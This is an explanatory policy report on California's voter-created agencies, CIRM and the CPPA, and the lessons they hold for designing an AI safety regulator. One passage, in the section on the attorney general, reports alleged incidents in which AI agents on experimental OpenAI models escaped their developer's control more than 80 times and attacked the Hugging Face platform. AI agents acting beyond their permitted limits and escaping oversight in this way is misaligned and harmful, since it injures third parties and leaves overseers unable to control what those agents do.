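# How agencies created by voter initiative have governed fast-moving technologies, and what their records mean for an AI safety regulator

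## The two agencies and how voters created them

The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) and the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) are state agencies that California voters created by ballot measure to deal with fast-changing fields. CIRM, created in 2004, funds stem cell research. The CPPA, created in 2020 and now also called CalPrivacy, writes and enforces rules on how businesses use personal data. In each case, a wealthy private citizen thought government was doing too little and asked voters to pass a law that legislators had not.

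People who want a regulator for advanced AI can also use a ballot initiative. In December 2025 a sponsor filed Initiative 25-0034, which would have created a seven-member California AI Safety Commission, but withdrew it in February 2026, so it never went to a vote. Those who draft or vote on the next such measure can learn from CIRM's twenty-two-year record and the CPPA's six-year record.

### From petition to law

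Article II of the state constitution defines the initiative as the voters' power to propose statutes and constitutional amendments and to adopt or reject them (50 Constitutions, *Voting, Initiative and Referendum, and Recall*). The sponsor writes the whole text and sends it to the attorney general, who prepares an official title and summary. Once these are complete, the sponsor may start collecting signatures (California Secretary of State, 2026).

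To qualify a statute for the California ballot, a sponsor needs signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes cast in the last race for governor. A constitutional amendment needs 8 percent. The number of signatures therefore rises and falls with turnout. In 2004 the figures were 373,816 and 598,105 (California Secretary of State, 2004). In 2020 they were 623,212 and 997,139, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group. The California Secretary of State's *Statewide Ballot Initiative Guide* lists 546,651 and 874,641 for the 2026 cycle. The November 2026 governor's race will reset the figures, so sponsors can't use the current ones to budget for 2028.

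Officials can check a petition by random sample, but it passes that check only if its projected number of valid signatures exceeds the legal minimum by a set margin. For one constitutional amendment in 2026, the California Secretary of State required 962,106 projected valid signatures, a tenth more than the minimum. A measure must qualify at least 131 days before the general election. The sponsor may withdraw it until the Secretary of State certifies it for the ballot, which happened on June 25 in 2026.

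An initiative passes by a simple majority, and the governor cannot veto it. Under Article II, section 10, of Justia's *California Constitution*, a new initiative statute takes effect five days after the Secretary of State files the official count, and if two winning measures conflict, the one with more yes votes prevails. The same section contains the rule that matters most to anyone designing an agency. The legislature may amend or repeal an initiative statute only by passing another statute that voters then approve, "unless the initiative statute permits amendment or repeal without the electors' approval." A sponsor who wants legislators to be able to fix mistakes must therefore include that permission, usually called the amendment clause. According to SCOCAblog, a blog on the California Supreme Court, voters and legislators do not endlessly undo each other's work because voters have the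 last word.

An initiative statute and an initiative constitutional amendment both pass by simple majority, but they differ in legal force. A statute joins the state's ordinary codes, is subordinate to the constitution, and cannot do anything the legislature lacks the power to do. An amendment changes the constitution, and the California Association of Realtors' *Ballot Basics* tells the association's members that only another vote of the people can change it back. In the 2026 cycle, an amendment needed 327,990 more signatures than a statute.

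Legislators may discuss a proposed initiative but cannot edit it, so its quality and fairness depend on whoever wrote it. In November 2026, for example, Californians passed Proposition 38, which authorizes $8.4 billion for immunology research, and half of the money will go to a research group that the measure's billionaire backer also funds, according to Dembosky (2026), in *California voters pass billionaire's measure to bankroll his own medical lab*. The clause that allots this half sets conditions for the recipient without naming it, according to the text in the California Secretary of State's *California Immunology Research and Cures Initiative*. The recipient must be an immunology nonprofit that existed by January 1, 2025, with a site of at least 200,000 square feet, $250 million in donations or pledges, and a tie to a University of California campus whose hospitals admit more than 35,000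 patients a year. The state health department selects the recipient, but these conditions leave it very little choice.

### CIRM and the gap in federal funding

Stem cells are unspecialized cells that can turn into other kinds of cell and copy themselves for long periods. Researchers hoped to use them to replace tissue that patients lose to diabetes, Parkinson's disease or spinal injury. The most versatile kind comes from human embryos five to seven days after fertilization, usually spare ones donated by couples at fertility clinics, and the use of embryos made the research morally and politically controversial. The federal government spent more than $180 million on stem cell research of all kinds in fiscal year 2002, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2004), the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, but President George W. Bush had restricted federal funding for work on embryonic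 cells in 2001.

Robert Klein II, a wealthy financier, was the architect of the response, Proposition 71, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$3-Billion Bond to Fund Stem Cell Research*. The measure asked voters to let the state sell $3 billion in bonds, up to $350 million a year, and create an institute, CIRM, to distribute the money as grants and loans. The Legislative Analyst's Office put the full cost at about $6 billion over thirty years, including interest. CIRM had to give priority to research unlikely to get federal money, and it could not fund human reproductive cloning. In return for the funding, the state would receive a share of the income from patents and licenses.

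A 29-member board, the Independent Citizens' Oversight Committee, governed the institute. Some seats went to University of California campuses, and according to the same analysis, the university was expected to receive part of the grants. This arrangement put people who understood the science in charge of the money, but it also built in a conflict of interest.

Proposition 71 both amended the California constitution and enacted a statute. Article XXXV, section 1, as given in Justia's *California Constitution*, establishes CIRM in a single sentence, and a later section adds a right to conduct stem cell research. State law already allowed the research, but the amendment prevented the legislature from abolishing the institute or withdrawing that permission on its own. The measure won 59.1 percent of the vote on November 2, 2004, nearly five points more than John Kerry, the Democratic candidate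 for president, received in California that day. *California Says 'Yes' to Stem-Cell Research* (Knight, 2004), a report in *Nature*, described biologists celebrating on the night Bush won re-election.

With its money running out, CIRM stopped taking applications for new projects on July 1, 2019, and had $132 million left that October, according to IVN's *California Elections 2020*. Its supporters went back to the ballot with Proposition 14, which authorized another $5.5 billion in bonds. The Associated Press (2020) put the total cost at about $7.8 billion over some thirty years and reported that $1.5 billion would go to Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, stroke, epilepsy and similar conditions. In the findings section of *The California Stem Cell Research, Treatments, and Cures Initiative of 2020*, as published by the California Attorney General, the sponsors credited CIRM with more than 1,000 projects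 at 70 institutions. Because CIRM was already in the constitution, its supporters could use an ordinary initiative statute, which requires fewer signatures than a constitutional amendment.

Proposition 14 passed by 366,464 votes out of nearly 17 million. Support had fallen by eight points in sixteen years. Vote totals cannot show why, but one of the original reasons for the institute had certainly weakened. CIRM's founders had written their measure around Bush's limits, which President Barack Obama lifted in 2009, less than five years after the original vote. The institute still had a permanent place in the constitution.

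### The CPPA and the 2018 privacy law

The CPPA grew out of the California Consumer Privacy Act, which the agency's sponsor, San Francisco real estate developer Alastair Mactaggart, had helped bring about. He was about to put a privacy initiative on the 2018 ballot but withdrew it when legislators passed the act. The act gave consumers the right to see the data a business held on them, have it deleted, and forbid its sale. It applied to companies that had more than $25 million in annual revenue, handled the data of 50,000 or more consumers, households or devices, or earned at least half their revenue from selling personal data.

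Its enforcement was weak. Only the state Department of Justice could seek penalties, up to $2,500 per violation or $7,500 for an intentional one, and a business that fixed the problem within 30 days of a warning owed nothing. Any later legislature could also rewrite the law, because it was an ordinary statute. *California's Proposition 24*, an analysis by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), recounted how technology companies' lobbyists spent much of 2019 trying to weaken the law, and predicted that privacy groups would have to oppose them in every session. Mactaggart and his allies made the same case to voters. They wanted a law that legislators could strengthen but not weaken, and an agency whose only job was to enforce it.

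Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). In the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2020), the Legislative Analyst wrote that the agency would investigate violations, assess penalties and develop regulations. It would have a five-member board and receive at least $10 million a year from the state's general fund. The measure also lets the agency audit businesses. The governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders appoint the board. A business that loses before the CPPA can challenge the decision in a state trial court.

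Rulemaking, the process of notice, public comment and review by which an agency makes binding regulations, was the largest part of the new agency's job. A statute may tell businesses to honor a consumer's request not to sell data, for example, and leave it to regulations to define what counts as a request and how the business must respond. The attorney general had written the regulations under the 2018 law. Proposition 24 gave that task to the CPPA, along with a long list of new subjects, including when a company must review its own ability to protect data. Most of the measure did not take effect until January 2023, but the agency and its duty to write rules began immediately. The Department of Justice kept its power to sue, and it can order the CPPA to drop an investigation while the department pursues its own.

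Some of the loudest opposition came from the left. The ACLU of California, the Consumer Federation of California and Color of Change, a racial justice group, argued in the voter guide that the sponsor had written the measure behind closed doors with input from technology companies, had rejected nearly every suggestion from eleven privacy and consumer groups, and had left people to rely on an untested agency. They warned that a company that broke the law might get only a light penalty if it cooperated with the agency. In political science terms, they were predicting capture, in which an agency serves those it regulates or funds instead of the public. Common Sense Media, the California NAACP and a Consumer Reports analyst supported the measure, citing its tougher penalties.

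These are campaign arguments, and the guide prints a notice that no official agency has checked them. The Legislative Analyst's neutral account supports parts of both sides' arguments. Proposition 24 ended the 30-day grace period and set a penalty of up to $7,500 for violations of minors' privacy rights. It also raised the size threshold from 50,000 to 100,000 consumers or households and stopped counting devices, changes that would generally leave fewer businesses under the law.

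The measure won clearly on November 3, 2020. The table gives the official returns for 2004 from Statewide Database, an archive of California election data, and for 2020 from the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020).

| Measure | Legal form | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 71 (2004), created CIRM | Constitutional amendment and statute | 7,018,059 (59.1%) | 4,867,090 (40.9%) |
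| Proposition 14 (2020), refinanced CIRM | Statute | 8,588,618 (51.1%) | 8,222,154 (48.9%) |
| Proposition 24 (2020), created the CPPA | Statute | 9,384,625 (56.2%) | 7,305,431 (43.8%) |

### Limits of the comparison

CIRM awards research grants, while the CPPA regulates businesses. Universities and companies apply to CIRM for money, so there is a constant risk that board members will favor institutions they work for. Businesses mostly don't want to be regulated, and lobbying, lawsuits or a shortage of staff could weaken the CPPA. CIRM does set standards, but only for research it funds, and scientists who dislike them can decline the grant. Its record is therefore most useful on boards, conflicts of interest and oversight, while the CPPA's is more useful on writing rules, hiring staff and handling pressure. An AI safety regulator would mostly do the latter kind of work, so the CPPA is the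 closer model, though it is younger and has a much shorter record.

Two cases can suggest causes but not prove them. Both agencies operate under the same constitution, courts and state government, so a problem they share might come from the ballot route or from conditions in California. Neither can be compared with an agency that legislators created in the same year for the same purpose. If the CPPA finished a set of rules late, the cause could equally be a rigid statute, a small staff or a hard subject. Both measures also had rich sponsors and passed, and a measure that failed, or that its sponsor withdrew, leaves no agency to study.

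The inference that a clause caused a problem is firmer when an auditor traces the problem to the clause, a court strikes the clause down, or an official cites it as the reason for a decision. A bad outcome that merely came after the clause took effect is much weaker evidence against it.

Neither agency has dealt with an industry as concentrated as frontier AI. CIRM works with dozens of research institutions and the CPPA with businesses across the whole economy, while a handful of developers make the most advanced AI models. Those developers employ many of the people who understand the technology best, and a regulator would have to recruit from the same small pool.

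## Choosing between an initiative, the legislature and an existing office

Someone who wants California to regulate advanced AI can ask voters to create an agency, ask legislators to create one, or seek new duties for an existing office such as the attorney general's. These options overlap, because voters can also give new duties to an existing office, and legislators can set up a small new unit inside a large department. Lawmakers and private sponsors have tried most of the combinations since 2024.

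| Proposal | Who enacts it | Body that oversees developers | Who can seek or impose penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Legislature | New Board of Frontier Models, inside an existing agency | Attorney general | Governor vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Legislature | No new body; the Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports | Attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
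| RAISE Act (New York) | Legislature | New office inside the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Children's AI measure (California) | Voters | No new body; the attorney general receives audit reports | Attorney general | Sponsors dropped it, 2026 |
| AI Safety Commission measure (California) | Voters | New independent commission | The commission | Sponsor withdrew it, February 2026 |

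Only the AI Safety Commission measure would have let a new body impose fines itself, as the CPPA does. All the others left penalties to the attorney general.

### New duties for an existing office

The best reason to use an existing office is speed. The attorney general already has lawyers, investigators, subpoena power and broad statutes to enforce, while a new agency must first find a board and a staff.

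California's legislature took this approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare 2025) traces the law to an independent report by scholars who advised the state on frontier AI. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law created no regulator, nobody can update its core duties by regulation. The Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, but legislators must pass another bill to adopt them.

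Attorney General Rob Bonta has also used powers that predate any AI law. When OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, reorganized its business, he investigated for a year and a half under his authority over charities. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) lists the concessions he won, which require the company to use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California.

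A harder test began in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Bonta opened an investigation in August, served a subpoena in late September and sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The case relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation and court orders on how OpenAI tests its models, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026).

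Those penalties could be small. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If it instead counted each of the roughly 700 agents that allegedly took part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would owe $1.75 million. Courts can also count violations by the number of customers a company misled, which could make the total far larger. Still, the orders on testing probably matter more than the money.

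The suit also shows a weakness of relying on a prosecutor. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. These are one side's claims in a case that has barely started, but if they are right, an office with strong general powers went months without a full account of what happened. A licensing agency could demand such records from developers before they train a model, and refuse a license to any that didn't provide them.

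Existing offices also need money for new work. The state's fiscal advisers estimated that enforcing the 2026 children's measure would cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). An attorney general must also handle the state's other legal work, and the next one may care less about AI.

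### A new agency by ordinary law

Legislators can create an agency with as much power as one created by initiative statute. They can hold hearings first and correct mistakes later by majority vote. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator who wrote California's 2025 chatbot law, made this case against the children's measure, telling CalMatters that legislative hearings "will provide the broader public an opportunity to comment and provide input."

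SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, came closest to giving California a frontier AI regulator this way. It would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within the existing Government Operations Agency. The governor and legislative leaders would have appointed the members, with seats for industry, open-source developers, and experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The agency would have updated by regulation each year which models the law covered, subject to the board's approval. The attorney general would have enforced the law in court.

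The bill split the AI industry, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. He did not object to the board, but the bill that succeeded a year later had none, which suggests that its supporters thought they could give it up.

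New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers and so has examiners, lawyers and a hiring system. The Paypers, a payments news site, wrote in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. The office has no enforcement record yet, so it is too early to say whether it will avoid the delays of a wholly new agency.

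Going through the legislature has two well-known weaknesses. A governor can veto the bill, and a later legislature can weaken the law. Newsom used his veto again in 2025 on AB 1064, a strict bill on children's chatbots. But he also signed more than twenty AI bills in the two years to December 2025, by Klaus and colleagues' count. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that more followed in September 2026, some of them on independent audits.

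Legislators have since become bolder. On December 7, 2026, Senator Josh Becker and Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the new bills, Mowshowitz (2026) says it would limit the share of computing power that developers may spend on AI research, require minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using new models for AI research. Government would decide how the limits change over time. Mowshowitz thinks the bill would have been far outside mainstream debate a year earlier. Also on December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which builds on SB 53 and has the Assembly speaker as co-author.

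Neither bill is law, and both may change a great deal. But they weaken one argument for an initiative, that legislators won't address the subject. Newsom's vetoes are also a poor guide to whether the next governor, who takes office in January 2027, will sign a bill.

### A new agency by initiative

An initiative lets sponsors bypass a governor who has vetoed their bill. After Newsom vetoed AB 1064, its supporters put much of the same language into a ballot measure, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Limits on amending an initiative later appeal most to people who expect a rich industry to lobby for years after the vote.

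Getting a measure onto the ballot is expensive. Sponsors of California measures in 2024 paid an average of $15.08 per required signature, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. At that price, the 546,651 signatures for a statute in the 2026 cycle would have cost about $8.2 million, and the 874,641 for a constitutional amendment about $13.2 million. Advertising adds to the cost. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating drivers as employees, and an AI measure could face opponents with as much to spend.

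For 2028, each additional million votes in the November 2026 governor's race adds 50,000 signatures, or about $750,000 at the 2024 rate.

Sponsors also have little time to collect signatures. The Secretary of State suggested that they turn in signatures by April 17, 2026, if they wanted officials to check them by random sample. The AI Safety Commission measure, filed on December 1, 2025, did not get its title and summary until February 4. That left 72 days, so its sponsor would have needed about 7,600 valid signatures a day. A sponsor who wants the full six months to collect signatures before a similar date in 2028 would need to file by about August 2027.

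Most initiatives proposed in California fail. Klaus and colleagues count 2,152 that sponsors have submitted for a title and summary since the process began in 1911. Nineteen percent collected enough signatures, and voters approved 35 percent of those that reached the ballot, so about one in fifteen became law. Many of these proposals never had a real campaign, and a well-funded sponsor has better odds.

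A measure can succeed without a public vote if its sponsor withdraws it in exchange for a bill they like, as Mactaggart did in 2018. In June 2026, Democratic leaders were making such deals to clear the November ballot, according to LAist's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026). The threat of a ballot measure works only if legislators believe the sponsor can pay for signatures and win.

### The AI measures filed for November 2026

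By early December 2025, sponsors had filed five AI initiatives in California. None of them went before voters.

Jim Steyer, chief executive of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, filed the first measure on October 22. It would have barred minors from some chatbots and let children who suffered harm sue for damages. OpenAI responded on December 5 with a measure that CalMatters found largely repeated existing law, and critics accused the company of trying to block stronger protections. Neither measure would have created an agency, and both would have voided any rival AI safety measure that won fewer votes.

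The other three would have. Poornima Ramarao and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) proposed a Charitable Research Oversight Board inside the state Department of Justice. Ramarao's son, Suchir Balaji, was a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024. The board could have reversed a research charity's conversion to a for-profit company, even one completed as early as January 2024, and so reopened the settlement that Bonta had just reached with OpenAI. The campaign's website asked Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other rich people for money.

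Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political campaign experience, filed the remaining two. One was the AI Safety Commission measure. The other would have placed a seven-member Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission inside the Department of Justice to supervise AI companies incorporated as nonprofits or public benefit corporations (for-profit companies with a stated social purpose).

According to SFist, which drew on reporting by Politico and the New York Post, OpenAI looked into Oldham's background and found that his stepsister was a senior employee of Anthropic, a rival AI developer. It also found that his mother was friends with, and had invested with, an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case against OpenAI. OpenAI filed a complaint asking the Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign finance watchdog, to investigate Oldham's connections. The company also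 questioned whether he had ties to CANI.

Oldham denied coordinating with anyone. He told Politico he wrote the measures himself with help from chatbots, had not been close to his stepsister for twenty years, and had never heard of CANI. He said he had meant to raise awareness and had not planned a serious campaign. Anthropic said it had no part in the measures and opposed them, and it objected to what it called an apparent personal attack on its employee. Oldham blamed his withdrawal on "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI." The state notified county election officials of the withdrawal on February 26, 2026 (Hackeling, 2026, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046*).

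The complaint and Oldham's account of the pressure on him are both allegations. Still, one company's inquiries were enough to make a sponsor without money or allies give up three weeks after he could start collecting signatures. Anyone who files a similar measure should expect opponents to look into their family ties, investors and employers, and would do better to disclose them on the first day.

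Steyer and OpenAI had announced on January 9 that they were merging their measures. The combined text required companies to estimate users' ages and send independent safety audits to the attorney general, and it banned advertising aimed at children. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the text also dropped the right to sue that Common Sense Media had first proposed and left enforcement to the attorney general. According to LAist, one advocate complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and shut out groups that had worked with him on legislation. Opponents of Proposition 24 made a similar complaint in 2020.

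Padilla argued that the merged measure would be hard to revise because it amended the constitution, and CalMatters had also described it as a constitutional amendment. However, the attorney general's official title lists it as an initiative statute. Padilla's point about hearings applies to either form.

Common Sense Media and OpenAI later dropped the measure, and legislators passed a children's chatbot law that OpenAI supported. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires companies to write safety plans and alert parents to threats of self-harm, and makes companies legally liable if they fail to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The ballot threat may have helped the law pass, but so did public anger over the death of Adam Raine, the California teenager for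 whom legislators named it. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself.

Other states offer few examples to follow. The Colorado General Assembly's *2025-2026 #370 AI Regulation* shows that sponsors withdrew an initiative titled "AI Regulation" before its first hearing. Voters elsewhere have mostly dealt with AI through measures on data centers. By August 11, 2026, four local data center measures had gone to a vote, and a majority favored tighter limits each time, according to Ballotpedia (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no sign of an AI measure for California's 2028 ballot.

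### What officials do after an initiative passes

An initiative that voters approve may still not work as its sponsors intended. *Stealing the Initiative* (Gerber, Lupia, McCubbins and Kiewiet, 2001) followed a set of California initiatives after election day and found that officials often carried them out only in part. An initiative needs legislators to provide money and departments to write rules and assign staff. Sponsors tend to go to the ballot because such officials have refused to act, so the people in charge of a new law may be the ones who opposed it.

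In a 2004 article in the *Journal of Politics*, Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins argued that officials are more likely to comply with a voter initiative when few of them have to act, when outsiders can easily see whether they have acted, and when someone can punish them for refusing. A clause that sets a tax rate does well on all three conditions, while an instruction to keep AI systems safe does badly because people can disagree for years about whether an agency has followed it.

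This research makes a fair case for a dedicated agency. A board whose only job is to carry out the measure has less reason to neglect it than an attorney general who campaigned against it. But the agency still depends on other officials. The governor and legislative leaders usually appoint the board, legislators control any money beyond the guaranteed minimum, and the state's Office of Administrative Law must approve regulations. A governor can also pressure the agency directly, as Newsom did when he wrote to the CPPA in 2025 about its draft automated decision rules. A drafter can reduce the risk that officials will stall the agency by limiting how many of them must act before it can start work and giving each a public deadline.

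### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress can override any of these choices, because the US Constitution puts valid federal law above all state law, including voter initiatives and amendments to California's constitution.

So far, federal officials have threatened state AI laws more than they have displaced them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration must persuade a court or Congress to do so. Klaus and colleagues note that the order suggests leaving lawful child safety rules to the states, so a children's measure faces less risk than a frontier AI regulator.

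According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, Congress still seemed unable to agree on AI rules in December 2026. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. A drafter should therefore plan for years of uncertainty, during which companies may challenge the agency's rules in court.

Article III, section 3.5, of the state constitution forbids a California agency, including one created by initiative, to stop enforcing a state law on the ground that federal law overrides it, unless an appellate court has said so. A new AI regulator would have to keep defending its statute until such a ruling. If the court ruled against the statute, the attorney general's lawyers could move to other cases, but a standalone agency might keep its board and guaranteed budget with little left to regulate. Legislators would need voters'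 approval to repurpose or close the agency, unless the measure let them do so themselves.

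## Deciding what the text fixes and who may change it

An amendment clause lets legislators change an initiative statute without another public vote. A strict clause protects a new agency from legislators who want to weaken it, but it also makes the drafter's mistakes harder to correct.

Both agencies' founding texts contain mistakes. Proposition 24's amendment clause gets the CPPA's name wrong, and its funding section mentions a "commission" that the measure does not create. Proposition 71 cited the wrong chapter of the state's rulemaking law in a definition, and nobody corrected it until Proposition 14, sixteen years later. These mistakes are trivial, but a badly chosen staff limit or a technical threshold that AI developers outgrow within a year would matter.

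### The clauses in Propositions 71 and 24

Proposition 71 barred legislators from amending the statute before "the third full calendar year following adoption" (California State Controller's Office, *Text of Proposed Laws*). Voters adopted the measure in November 2004, so legislators could first amend it in January 2007. An amending bill then needed "70 percent of the membership of both houses" and the governor's signature, and its final text had to be public for 14 days before each house voted. The bill also had to further the purposes of CIRM's grant and loan programs. Legislators could not amend the bond provisions at all.

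Part of CIRM's protection comes from the state constitution. Article XXXV bars the legislature and the governor from moving the institute's money to another purpose, according to Ballotpedia's *Article XXXV, California Constitution*. An early press account, the Center for Genetics and Society's *Prop. 71's fine print contains surprises*, described the measure as "built like a tank."

Proposition 24 is much easier to amend. Its text, in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020), requires only "a majority of the members of each house" and the governor's signature. But amendments must be "consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this act," which section 3 sets out in 23 principles. One allows changes that improve how the law works, provided they do not "compromise or weaken consumer privacy," and several mention the effect on business.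 The campaign's summary, Californians for Consumer Privacy's *Summary by Section*, called the result a "one-way ratchet."

| Measure | Senate votes needed (of 40) | Assembly votes needed (of 80) | What an amendment must do | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 71 (2004) | 28 | 56 | Help CIRM further the purposes of its grant and loan programs | No bill before 2007; 14 days' public notice; no changes to bond provisions |
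| Proposition 14 (2020) | 28 | 56 | Further the intent of the grant and loan programs | No waiting period |
| Proposition 24 (2020) | 21 | 41 | Further the purpose and intent in section 3 | Overrides conflicting laws passed after January 1, 2020 |

The January 2020 date in Proposition 24 stopped legislators from weakening privacy law during the campaign. Drafters should check these vote thresholds in the measures themselves, because *Special Vote Thresholds for Amending Voter-Approved Ballot Measures* (Micheli, 2026) lists a two-thirds requirement for Proposition 24 that is not in the proposition's text.

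All three clauses also require the governor's signature. Read literally, the clauses would prevent legislators from amending these laws by overriding a veto. A drafter who expects a hostile governor may want to leave out the signature requirement.

### How courts judge an amendment

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995). It concerned Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative that cut insurance rates and required the state's insurance commissioner to approve later increases. Legislators could amend it by a two-thirds vote, but only "to further its purposes." In 1990 they voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance, which guarantees, for example, that a builder will finish a job. Voter Revolt, which had drafted the initiative, asked the courts to strike down the exemption.

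The court began by presuming that the legislature had acted within its authority. It would uphold the exemption if "by any reasonable construction" the law furthered the initiative's purposes. But the justices decided for themselves what those purposes were, looking beyond the measure's opening statement of goals to its other provisions, the law it replaced and the material voters had received.

The exemption failed even this generous test. Legislators had said they were clarifying whether the initiative covered surety insurance, but the court found that the initiative plainly did. Amwest, a surety company, argued that surety rates were already stable, and the court answered that voters wanted the commissioner to check rates in advance to prevent future abuses. Amwest also argued that the exemption would let the commissioner concentrate on car insurance, but the court replied that voters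 had chosen to give the commissioner more work and that legislators could provide more staff.

Suppose voters gave an AI regulator authority over every developer above a certain size. A bill exempting one group of these developers so the agency could focus on the rest would be much like the surety exemption, and would probably fail for the same reason.

The court also reasoned that if judges did not check such amendments, drafters would stop giving legislators any power to amend, and fixing even small errors would then require a statewide vote.

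Courts struck down two more changes to Proposition 103, according to Consumer Watchdog's *The Voters Prohibited the Legislature from Enacting Hostile Amendments to Prop 103* (2026). One, rejected in 1998, stopped the commissioner from ordering insurers to pay full refunds. The other, rejected in 2005, took over some of the commissioner's authority over rates. These cases show that courts have enforced the purpose condition. Consumer Watchdog wrote its list to oppose a pending insurance bill and included only laws that courts rejected, so the list doesn't show how often amendments survive.

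The protection is slow and depends on someone going to court. Five years passed between the surety exemption and the ruling against it. The attorney general defended the exemption, while the insurance commissioner, with separate lawyers, joined Voter Revolt in appealing. An AI regulator may also face the state's lawyers in court. Proposition 71 let CIRM hire outside counsel for specialized work, and an AI measure could go further by letting the agency challenge amendments in court with its own lawyers.

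An amendment clause also governs only laws that change the initiative. SCOCAblog explains that legislators may freely pass laws unrelated to an initiative's subject, and that courts look at the initiative's limits only when a related law changes what voters enacted.

### CIRM under a strict clause

Legislators began trying to change CIRM almost at once. By 2006 Senator Deborah Ortiz had carried two measures, SCA 13 and SB 401, to give the legislature more control over the institute, according to Capitol Weekly's *Senate approves stem cell measure*. A later bill, SB 771, passed the Senate, and Senator George Runner, one of its backers, said they had designed it to clear the 70 percent threshold. None of the three became law. In 2008 the governor vetoed SB 1565, by Runner and Senator Sheila Kuehl, which would have set rules for CIRM's intellectual property and requested an outside review of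 its governance. The two senators then wrote to the Little Hoover Commission, the state's independent oversight body, which carried out the review.

Senator Elaine Alquist introduced SB 1064 to carry out the commission's 2009 recommendations, according to the California State Controller's Office. CIRM's board told two of its members to negotiate with her, and Torres and Roth (2010) reported a compromise that May in *Senate Bill No. 1064 (Alquist)*. CIRM wanted to remove the 50-employee limit in Proposition 71, and in return legislators got provisions meant to make therapies developed with CIRM's money affordable. It was the first bill affecting the agency that its board had endorsed, according to California Stem Cell Report (2010), a blog that follows CIRM. The Senate gave final approval 35 to 0 on August 25, as LegiScan's *Votes* records, and the governor signed the bill on September 30.

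The new law ended the staff limit but kept administrative spending capped at 6 percent of the bond money. It also required a performance audit every three years. It did not change who sat on the board, although that was central to the criticism of CIRM, according to the Institute of Medicine's *CIRM's Governance Structure* (2013).

California Stem Cell Report complained that the 70 percent rule let a handful of legislators decide the bill's fate. The rule did not block the bill in the Senate, where nobody voted no. It probably had its effect earlier, during bargaining, because a bill's author has good reason to win over the agency first when 13 absent or opposed senators can stop the bill. CIRM had a reason to bargain because it needed the legislature's help to hire more people, but it had no similar need to change its board.

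The Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body, noted that either legislators or voters could change CIRM's structure. But CIRM had already rejected many of the Little Hoover Commission's proposals as inconsistent with Proposition 71. The Institute of Medicine's review, which CIRM had commissioned, urged the agency to reconsider. The review concluded that the structure protected CIRM from political pressure but did not provide independent oversight of the agency.

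*Senate Constitutional Amendment No. 7* (LegiScan), proposed in 2017, would have removed CIRM from the constitution. It needed a two-thirds vote in each house, which took one fewer senator than amending the statute. It also needed a public vote, which was never held.

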